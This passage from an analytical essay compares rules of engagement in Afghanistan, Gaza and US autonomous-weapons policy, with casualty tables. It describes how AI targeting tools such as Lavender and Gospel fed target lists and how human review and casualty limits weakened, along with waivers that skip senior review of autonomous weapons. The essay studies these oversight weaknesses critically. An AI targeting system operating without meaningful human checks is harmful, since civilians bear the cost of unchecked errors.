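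The new emphasis made a mistake more likely, but the shootdown also depended on a gunfight, a false code and a misread display. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft without shooting down an airliner. Only two of those challenges went to commercial flights, although more than 1,000 such flights crossed the area each week, so most crews were telling commercial flights from other aircraft. After one challenge, on 8 June, a British Airways pilot turned as ordered and had a near miss with another airliner.

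The 2003 shootdowns in Iraq fit the pattern less well. In February 1991, a software fault kept a Patriot battery from engaging an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. That failure may have encouraged the habit of firing early, but neither the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board's summary makes the connection. The Patriot's settings reflect a more general fear of mass missile attack.

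A rule that tells crews to fire earlier or wait longer can only exchange mistaken shootdowns for missed attackers, or the reverse, as with the sensors in Ye's industrial plants. Better identification reduces both errors. Fogarty wanted Aegis to show height on its large screens, and Crowe wanted it to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The senior British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off. But commanders can reissue rules within days or months, whereas the known weakness in encrypted IFF had lasted through years of exercises and into the war.

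## Airstrike rules in Afghanistan: tightened in 2009, loosened in 2017

Troops fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan could sometimes back away from a firefight instead of bombing the house that the shots came from, whereas a warship's crew facing an unidentified aircraft must either fire or risk being hit. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of American and NATO-led forces in Afghanistan, told troops to consider backing away more often. In 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis removed a different limit on airstrikes in the same war.

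### What McChrystal restricted

McChrystal tightened the rules while the war was going badly. According to NATO figures cited in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017), attacks on Afghan government infrastructure were 156 per cent higher in the first five months of 2009 than in the same months of 2008. On 4 May, American airstrikes during a long firefight in Farah province killed dozens of villagers. US Central Command concluded that the strikes were lawful but, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), recommended treating the avoidance of civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success".

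McChrystal's tactical directive of 2 July was also stricter than the law required. It told commanders to limit close air support (airstrikes that help troops on the ground) against houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, gives the example of Taliban fighters who take cover in a residential compound. Coalition troops could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for aircraft. Afghan forces were to carry out all house searches, and coalition troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence.

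The directive still let commanders protect troops in direct combat. Before the directive's release, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the goal was to keep close air support for forces in imminent danger of being overrun. Like the "except in action" clause in the US Navy's 1948 gunnery rules, this exception was an override written into the rule.

McChrystal justified the limits on military grounds, arguing that killing civilians would turn Afghans against the coalition. "We must avoid the trap of winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats," he wrote. He admitted that restraint put his troops at risk, but argued that an alienated population put them at far greater risk. By his argument, the coalition itself would bear much of the harm, H, in the earlier sum.

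### Fewer deaths for each weapon

The *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010), from the United Nations Assistance Mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), records 359 civilian deaths from airstrikes in 2009, down from 552 in 2008, and gives the directive as the apparent reason for the drop. UNAMA's *Parties to Afghan Conflict Should Escalate Protection of Civilians in 2011* (2011) records 171 for 2010.

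Deaths might have fallen because the coalition was bombing less, so the table compares them with the number of weapons that aircraft released. The monthly weapons totals come from *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics* (2013), published by AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the region. The 2008 total comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision Key to Close Air Support Success*, which calls it a count of sorties, though its 2010 figure matches the Air Force's count of weapons. UNAMA's death counts for the first half of each year come from the Afghanistan Analysts Network (2010), and the second-half counts were calculated by subtracting these from the annual totals.

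| Period | Weapons released | Civilian deaths from airstrikes | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5,215 | 552 | 10.6 |
| January–June 2009 | 2,081 | 191 | 9.2 |
| July–December 2009 | 2,066 | 168 | 8.1 |
| January–June 2010 | 1,439 | 69 | 4.8 |
| July–December 2010 | 3,661 | 102 | 2.8 |

Aircraft released almost as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008 but killed less than a third as many civilians. The first six months under the directive look disappointing mainly because of one strike. On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters in Kunduz province hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a riverbed, and villagers came to collect the fuel. An airstrike hit the tankers early the next morning, and UNAMA counted 74 civilian deaths. Without those deaths, the rate for that half-year would have been about 4.5 civilian deaths per 100 weapons released.

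According to accounts of the later inquiries, the German colonel who requested the Kunduz strike had reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were near the tankers. If so, he avoided the restriction by claiming the exception for troops in danger. The pilots had little means of checking the claim.

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Larry Lewis for the US Joint Staff, reports that approval rules in 2005 and tactical directives in 2007 and 2008 had failed to stop the worst incidents. Lewis credits the improvement after mid-2009 to clearer guidance, better training and consistent pressure from commanders. But an earlier study by Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard found that the directives were less effective than they might have been, according to Type Investigations (2013).

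Total civilian deaths in Afghanistan rose from 2,118 in 2008 to 2,777 in 2010. The increase came from the Taliban and other insurgents, whom the directive did not bind. They killed 1,160 civilians in 2008 and 2,080 in 2010.

### Did the rules cost soldiers' lives?

Coalition losses rose as civilian deaths from airstrikes fell. By the usual count, about 300 coalition troops died in 2008, 520 in 2009 and 710 in 2010. Critics said the rules kept air support from troops who needed it. Senator John McCain later complained that Americans had too often seemed to be fighting "with one hand tied behind their back".

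The critics' best-known case was an ambush at Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border, on 8 September 2009. Officers at a nearby base turned down repeated calls for artillery, and five Americans died. Survivors blamed the new rules, while military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the base. Both may be partly right, because an officer who expects trouble over civilian deaths may refuse a request that the written rule allows. The Stark's officers similarly hesitated, although their rules let them defend themselves.

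General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, found signs of such overcaution. Kolenda (2016) writes in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* that some commanders had added their own restrictions. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* describes concern that troops had avoided calling in aircraft even when appropriate. American rules normally let junior commanders add restrictions, but Petraeus's revised directive of August 2010 barred them from doing so without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010). He also required troops to confirm that no civilians were present before a strike, except in self-defence. Aircraft then released more than twice as many weapons in the second half of 2010 as in the first, and deaths per weapon fell again. At least some of the earlier reduction in air support had evidently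 not been necessary to protect civilians.

Kolenda, who advised three of the coalition's commanders, attributes the jump in military deaths mainly to the arrival of American reinforcements, who had to fight their way into Taliban strongholds. He argues that if the rules were to blame, deaths in ground combat should have stayed high, because that is when troops most need aircraft. By his figures, the rate of troop deaths in ground combat was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, which was before the first directive.

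This comparison skips 2009 and 2010, the years in dispute. Kolenda also reports that deaths in ground combat per deployed American fell by 26 per cent from 2010 to 2011, but Petraeus had by then removed the extra restrictions, so critics of those restrictions could cite the same figure. Kolenda also helped design the reforms he defends. Lewis likewise says the available data suggested no harm to the mission and no increase in coalition casualties.

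Restraint may also have saved soldiers by preventing revenge attacks. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* describes a study of 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes over 15 months, in which insurgent attacks rose substantially after coalition forces harmed civilians. Felter and Shapiro, who worked on that research, also cite an internal coalition study in which the increase lasted 14 weeks. They describe a Marine battalion in Helmand province that held its fire in January 2010 while a crowd threw rocks and bricks, injuring several Marines. In the following months, the battalion was among the most successful units at finding roadside bombs, largely because residents told the Marines where the bombs were.

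The measured benefit to troops was modest, however. Shapiro estimated that avoiding ten average incidents in Helmand would mean six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty, according to RFE/RL. A unit that took two casualties to avoid those incidents would be worse off by that measure. McChrystal's case therefore depended mostly on his claim that the population's support would decide the war, which cannot be tested by counting attacks. On the available evidence, the directive probably did not cause the jump in coalition deaths, but it may have led to some deaths where officers applied it too strictly.

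### Mattis removes the proximity requirement

On 3 October 2017, Mattis told the Senate and House armed services committees that he had loosened the rules. President Donald Trump had promised in August to "lift restrictions and expand authorities" and left the details to Mattis. Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017) reports two changes.

The first change ended a requirement that troops be close to the enemy. Mattis said that American forces previously basically had to be in contact with the enemy before they could strike. Now General John Nicholson, the commander in Afghanistan, could also order strikes on Taliban fighters in a training camp or assembly area, far from any coalition or Afghan troops.

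The second change moved American and allied advisers from Afghan headquarters down to brigades and battalions. Afghan units needed these advisers to call in American aircraft, so many units that had been fighting without air support could now get it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *Political and Security Situation in Afghanistan* (2017), shows that Mattis was also sending more than 3,000 extra troops. He and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, hoped to break a stalemate and convince the Taliban that they could not win by fighting.

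The proximity requirement that Mattis lifted was different from McChrystal's restrictions. McChrystal had limited strikes on places where civilians were likely to be, while the proximity requirement limited strikes on enemies who were far from friendly forces, even if no civilians were nearby. Mattis announced no change to the protection for houses and promised to do "everything humanly possible" to protect innocent people. Outsiders could not check what else had changed, because the Pentagon keeps its rules of engagement classified.

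### More bombs, more deaths

The best-known estimate of civilian deaths after the 2017 change is by Neta Crawford, a political scientist and co-director of the Costs of War project at Brown University. Using UNAMA's annual counts, Crawford reported in December 2020 that civilian deaths from international airstrikes rose by about 330 per cent between 2016, the last full year before Trump took office, and 2019. International and Afghan airstrikes together killed 700 civilians in 2019, the most since the opening phase of the war in 2001 and 2002. Crawford linked the increase to the looser rules and to heavier bombing meant to gain leverage in peace talks.

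The number of weapons rose even faster, with US Air Force totals going from 1,337 in 2016 to 7,423 in 2019, about five and a half times as many. Deaths per weapon therefore fell by roughly a fifth, and heavier bombing is enough to account for the whole increase in deaths. These figures are rough because a single strike like the one at Kunduz can distort a year's total, but they provide no evidence that each bomb had become more dangerous to civilians.

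The relaxation still bears some responsibility, because its purpose was to allow more strikes. It is hard to say how much, since the new advisers, the extra troops and the effort to force the Taliban into talks would have increased bombing too. Task & Purpose's *What Mattis' New Rules of Engagement Mean for the War in Afghanistan* (2017) notes that aircraft had already released more weapons in August 2017 than in any month for five years. That was before Mattis's testimony, though commanders may have been using their new freedom before he described it in public. To isolate the effect of the proximity rule, a researcher would need to know which later strikes it would have forbidden and how many civilians those strikes killed, but the public totals do not separate those strikes from the rest.

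The two changes appear to have affected civilian deaths differently. After 2009, the coalition killed fewer civilians per weapon, even when it resumed heavy bombing. After 2017, it used many more weapons, and more civilians died even though each weapon killed slightly fewer on average. Neither approach won the war, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

### Why commanders accepted restraint

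McChrystal had spent years commanding the special operations units that hunted insurgent leaders in Iraq, and he was not averse to using force. He later told Felter and Shapiro that he had wanted his troops to understand that "the only thing that matters here is winning", and that they would win by convincing Afghans that the coalition was committed to protecting them.

The case study *From Principle to Practice* similarly concludes that the US military as a whole made serious efforts to reduce civilian deaths from airstrikes only when its doctrine called for winning the population's support, and that outside demands for openness and accountability had little immediate effect. President Hamid Karzai's repeated protests may have mattered more than this suggests, because they showed commanders that civilian deaths were losing them the cooperation of the government they were there to defend.

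This motive does not exist in every war. Felter and Shapiro point out that in a conventional war between states, civilian deaths do little to stop an army from massing its firepower and taking ground. A commander in such a war may still have legal and moral reasons to hold back. American commanders in Afghanistan in 2009 also believed that killing civilians was losing them the war.

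## Israeli strike rules and AI-assisted targeting in Gaza from October 2023

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. Within hours, the Israeli military told its officers that they could put many more civilians at risk in each airstrike. As its list of known targets ran low, it turned to artificial intelligence to find new ones.

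### The order of 7 October

The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to Israel Hayom (2024), the military issued it at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack. The main change was that mid-ranking officers could approve strikes on a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians risked being killed, according to ThePrint's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters report on the investigation. That number was a civilian casualty limit, above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden.

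The table draws on those two reports and on The Jerusalem Post, which gives more detail about the earlier rules.

| | Before 7 October 2023 | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians at risk in one strike | Often none allowed, sometimes up to five, rarely ten | Up to 20 |
| Who could accept a high risk to civilians | More senior officers only | Mid-ranking officers too |
| Junior militants | Only when alone outside | Also at home with family and neighbours |
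| Warning shots on the roof | Used to give civilians time to leave | Used less |

The high command approved a few strikes on senior Hamas leaders that it knew could endanger 100 or more civilians. In a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, said the accepted figure in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.

The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented and said this affected its choice of targets and which precautions were feasible. It also pointed out that Hamas places itself among civilians. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* adds that some commanders tried hard to maintain standards, while five senior officers described the prevailing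 mood with the same slang phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking without restraint.

A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake. In the earlier sum, that belief makes M, the loss from holding back, enormous. But one airstrike would not save the country, so the relevant M is what Israel would have lost by not bombing a particular junior fighter at home that night. That loss was usually much smaller, since the air force might find him alone later. Officers could reply that thousands of such men together made up the force that Israeli troops were about to meet on the ground. That is a serious argument, but anyone who adds up M across thousands of strikes must also add up H, the harm to civilians.

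Unlike a limit on each strike, a daily limit caps the total number of civilians that strikes may endanger in a day. An order of 8 October set that total at 500, according to Common Dreams. Reuters reports that the military also removed its daily limit. The sequence is unclear because Common Dreams presents the 500 figure as replacing an earlier limit, but the military most likely set the cap of 500 and later dropped it.

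A daily cap of 500 civilians at risk would have made a difference at the pace of Israel's strikes. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that by 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. At that pace, the cap would have allowed an average of just over one civilian at risk per target. If every strike had used its full allowance of 20, the air force would have reached the cap after 25 strikes.

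From November 2023 the military tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets. The limits remained far looser than before the war.

The monthly death toll later fell, but probably not because each strike had become safer. Gaza's health authorities counted more than 15,000 dead in the first two months and about 45,000 after 14 months, so the monthly average fell by roughly two thirds. Israel fired about 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks and fewer in the next eight months combined, so the weekly rate fell by at least 80 per cent. The periods do not match exactly and ground fighting also killed people, but these figures show no fall in deaths per munition like the one that followed tighter rules in Afghanistan.

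### What Gospel and Lavender take in and produce

Israeli analysts used to compile their target bank, a list of precise locations to strike, largely by hand. According to the NZ Herald, they had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then checked that the target was lawful. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had produced about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that "once the machine was activated" it generated 100 a day.

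The targeting system Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, draws on intercepted communications, satellite and drone images, social networks and other intelligence. Hundreds of algorithms search this material for patterns, and Gospel combines their predictions into proposed coordinates for tunnels, rocket launchers and other targets. An analyst vets each proposal before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, which reduced a week's work to half an hour.

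Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on media reports, says Gospel's targets also include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into pressuring Hamas.

Lavender deals with people. It gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch bases its explanation on a presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool that it believes is Lavender or a close relative. The process has four steps:

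1. Analysts give the software data about people whom the military already suspects.
2. The software works out which characteristics those people share.
3. It looks for the same characteristics in everyone else and gives each person a score.
4. Officers choose the score above which they may treat someone as a target.

Step 4 has the same trade-off as Ye's industrial sensors. A lower threshold identifies more militants but also marks more people who are not militants.

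The method is weak at step 1 because the software starts with examples of suspects but no confirmed examples of innocent people. An American group that reviewed Israel's use of AI in the 2021 Gaza war found a similar gap. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military had not kept data on the targets its analysts rejected, so the system could not learn from those decisions. The military may have fixed this since.

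War also makes some of Lavender's evidence less reliable. A person's score could rise if they belonged to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed phones or addresses. People fleeing bombing also change addresses, and may lose or share phones.

Another tool, called Where's Daddy?, tracks a marked person's phone and alerts operators when it enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function, but warned that phone location is too imprecise to show that a specific person is there.

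The military disputes how reporters describe these systems. It has called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, also call such tools a very preliminary part of the targeting process. The military told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians.

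These statements may well describe the formal process accurately, but they do not establish how carefully officers followed it in October 2023.

### How human approval weakened

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on the Lavender system, which marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had blanket permission to adopt its lists without having to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. They knew that about 10 per cent of its results were errors, including people with a loose connection to a militant group or none. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

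The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer, so it is a poor guide to the average. The Washington Post's investigation reported vetting times from three minutes to five hours. But the Post's sources also described weaker checks. Two said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Another person familiar with the work thought halving the requirement was acceptable in wartime, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work".

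Estimates of civilian harm had also become quicker and cruder. In one campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that figure by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. At 25 per cent, a building with 80 residents would count as holding 20 people.

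The count did not include switched-off phones or children without phones. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and Gaza's only power station had run out of fuel, so many phones were probably dead. Officers compared the casualty limit with an estimate that was likely to be too low, so the limit gave less protection than it appeared to.

Senior commanders could not easily correct the mistakes because, according to former officials, intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Headquarters had a similar problem when its only information was the Vincennes's own report of an F-14.

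An officer still approved each strike, but often had little time or independent evidence to challenge it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that excessive trust in machines, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue were likely reasons for such short reviews. Grief may have been another reason. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynet said that everyone had lost people on 7 October and that the machine's objectivity made the work easier.

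Some of this followed from the system's purpose. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, had written before the war that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Human approval also gives someone a chance to notice a mistake.

### What the reported figures imply

The next calculation is illustrative. It treats figures from the two investigations as if they described a single process, which they may not.

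If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10 per cent were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700. The military's targeting centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If all of them had only checked Lavender's names, each would have had about 120 to check.

| Time per check | Total work for 37,000 names | Work for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 6 hours |
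| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours, or about 77 eight-hour shifts |

Checking each name takes 20 seconds. If the check only confirms that the target is male, it may catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but it leaves every wrongly marked man on the list.

Such short checks reflect what commanders required, since the number of names alone does not explain them. The same soldiers could have spent three minutes on each name and finished within a day. Even if most of them were busy with other work, three-minute checks were still possible.

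Five-hour checks would have taken about 11 weeks, longer than the seven weeks of heaviest bombing. A military that insisted on them would have had to strike far fewer people or wait. With checks this long, the machine's speed conflicts with careful approval, and more staff would help only if they also had independent intelligence to check against.

### Casualty counts and legal findings in 2025 and 2026

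In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a classified Israeli database of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active militants. By May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths in total. If all the other dead were civilians, civilians made up 83 per cent of the total.

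That share may be too high, because the database leaves out fighters whom the military killed but could not name. It could be too low if the ministry missed many civilian deaths. The military's first reply did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it called them incorrect, without explaining why.

According to the database, the military had killed about a fifth of the militants it had listed, including 100 to 300 senior Hamas operatives. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war. The campaign had badly weakened Hamas's leadership and infrastructure, but Hamas had recruited people faster than the military killed the junior members for whom it had loosened its rules.

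About 15 of every 16 people killed after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025 were civilians, according to data from the conflict monitor Acled in The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 deaths in the war. By February, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000. Neither total separates deaths in AI-assisted strikes from the rest.

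In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza (UN, 2025). Israel called the report "false and fabricated" (Burke, 2025, *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission says*). The commission does not officially speak for the UN (BBC, *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission of inquiry says*). Its finding covers much more than airstrikes, including the living conditions Israel imposed, so it is not a verdict on the October order or on Lavender.

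*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site Netzpolitik, discusses an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch warned only of a risk of violations, partly because it could not establish when the military used each tool or what other intelligence it had.

The 20-civilian limit raises a legal problem even without AI. Twenty expected civilian deaths might be proportionate in an attack on an important commander but not in one on a low-ranking fighter, so a strike within the limit could still be unlawful.

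The film NAZA, named after the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the argument in September 2026. It draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The military rejected as "completely false" a claim in the film that it had approved a strike risking 500 civilian deaths. It said there was no evidence for the claim and that nobody could independently verify the witness's role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026).

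Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that intelligence staff saw only part of the process, and that their estimates of civilian harm informed decisions that other people made. This is a reasonable caution about analysts' testimony, and the 500-death claim needs better evidence. The objection applies less to the October order, since the military itself acknowledges changing the rules.

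### Rules or machines?

IEMed (2025) concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already wanted mass killing and could not have carried it out on this scale without AI.

The first two days of the war give some support to the view that targets were scarce. According to Ben Daniel, who draws on the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, told ministers that it had hit 1,500 targets in about 48 hours. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and Halevi replied that his officers had not approved that many. A month later, the military no longer had a shortage of targets.

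The same exchange also weakens Ben Daniel's argument. Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets", and told Halevi to bring down buildings, so the government might have bombed heavily even without Gospel, using worse intelligence. The early pace of 750 targets a day was also faster than the 35-day average of about 430, so AI seems to have sustained the bombing more than it accelerated it. This comparison is imperfect because Gospel had been adding to the target bank before the war.

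The 2021 war is a better test of how the tools were used under tighter rules. Israel used its data tools to hit 450 targets in 11 days that year, or about 41 a day. By 2 November 2023, it credited Gospel with helping to strike 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 444 a day. The tools had probably improved in between, and Israel's war aims were much larger, but having the technology in 2021 had not been enough to produce bombing on the later scale.

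The changed rules probably did more than AI to increase civilian deaths. Under the old rules, Lavender's list would have been of limited use, because officers could strike junior militants only when they were alone outside, and its companion tool, Where's Daddy?, found them at home. The order allowed each strike to endanger more civilians and, by letting officers target junior militants at home, greatly increased the number of possible strikes. Lavender then supplied names, and Where's Daddy? supplied times and places. Without AI, strikes under the order would still have killed many more civilians than the old rules allowed, though the military might have run short of junior militants it could identify and find.

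The two changes also reinforced each other during approval. An officer has fewer reasons to reject a target when the casualty limit is high, and less time to look for those reasons when the queue is long. A daily cap would have counteracted both changes by limiting the total, regardless of how quickly targets were named or how many casualties each strike was allowed to risk.

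## Waivers and deadlines in US rules for military AI

The Pentagon wrote its wartime exception for autonomous weapons in advance, whereas the Israeli military relaxed its rules in an order issued within hours of an attack. The Pentagon's exception lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, waive the department's most senior review of a weapon in cases of "urgent military need". In 2026 the Trump administration set short deadlines for fielding AI and for rewriting the rules, while a Senate committee tried to put the review into law.

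### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its rules in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous system engages individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has already chosen. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack one particular formation of tanks, but autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, because a model does not count as a specific group.

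Both types must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser requirement than human approval of each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon but need not control it by hand, and that the government considers "appropriate" a flexible term. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing practice, but the directive does not require this, and it defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without an operator's further involvement.

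The armed services must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator. When the software changes, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

Unlike the fuze standard, which allows one failure in a million, the directive sets no figure. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds, and says that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon thus accepts some mistaken attacks so that the weapon will fire when its commander needs it.

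Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, an extra approval before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must agree at each stage.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
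| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | The equipment and training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Faults | The design limits their likelihood and effects | The services can reprogram the weapon quickly and are monitoring for new problems |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a further review |

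Many weapons are exempt from senior review, including all purely semi-autonomous ones. A second exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot's automatic mode appear to fit this second exemption. Senior review would therefore probably not have applied to a system like the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although the ordinary testing rules would have.

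A target-finding program like Lavender may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change would be sensible, since reports from Gaza suggest that human approval can become a formality well before anyone launches a weapon. The definitions are still under debate, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms rather than replacing them.

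### How the waiver works

Any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review requirement, so officials can ask to skip reviews they would otherwise have to carry out. The clause does not define "urgent military need", set an end date or require the review to take place later.

A waiver covers only the senior review, so the service that wants the weapon must still test it, obtain a legal review and allow for human judgment. But the senior review is where officials outside that service confirm that it has done these things. The Pentagon's operational testing office provides another outside check, mainly on major programmes.

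Very little is known about how often the Pentagon has used the clause. A spokesperson said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation is plausible because the exemptions are broad, but the second is also consistent with the spokesperson's wording, since a weapon with a waiver is not required to undergo review.

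Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the "significant loopholes" that the 2023 directive kept from the 2012 version. There is still no public record of a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the US Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex.

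The notice reveals an override but cannot stop it, like the indicator lamp on a generator in battle short. The committees do not have to publish the notices, so the public may not learn of an override.

The reporting duty also covers any successor to the directive. The Pentagon could avoid it by abolishing senior review, which would leave nothing to waive. But an earlier law requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and the reasons for it. Another requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Unless the Pentagon broke the law, Congress would probably learn of a major relaxation within weeks, though only after it had happened.

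### The January strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. It set a target of fielding new AI models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

The directive is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board's power might extend to it, including the testing rules that the Deputy Secretary's waiver does not cover. The reporting law might not apply to a decision by the board, because it covers waivers "under" the directive and the board would be acting under the strategy. This is a reading of the texts, and no public evidence shows that the board has used its power this way.

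The 30-day target does not by itself conflict with the directive. An AI model that summarises documents is not a weapon, and delaying it for months would protect nobody from a mistaken attack. The target would conflict with the directive if the Pentagon applied it to a model inside a weapon. Each new version could change how the weapon behaves, so testers would have to check again how it performs against an enemy trying to deceive it, and 30 days is very little time for that.

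### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It includes a provision to stop vendors from disabling AI that troops depend on, and it directed agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also rescinded NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

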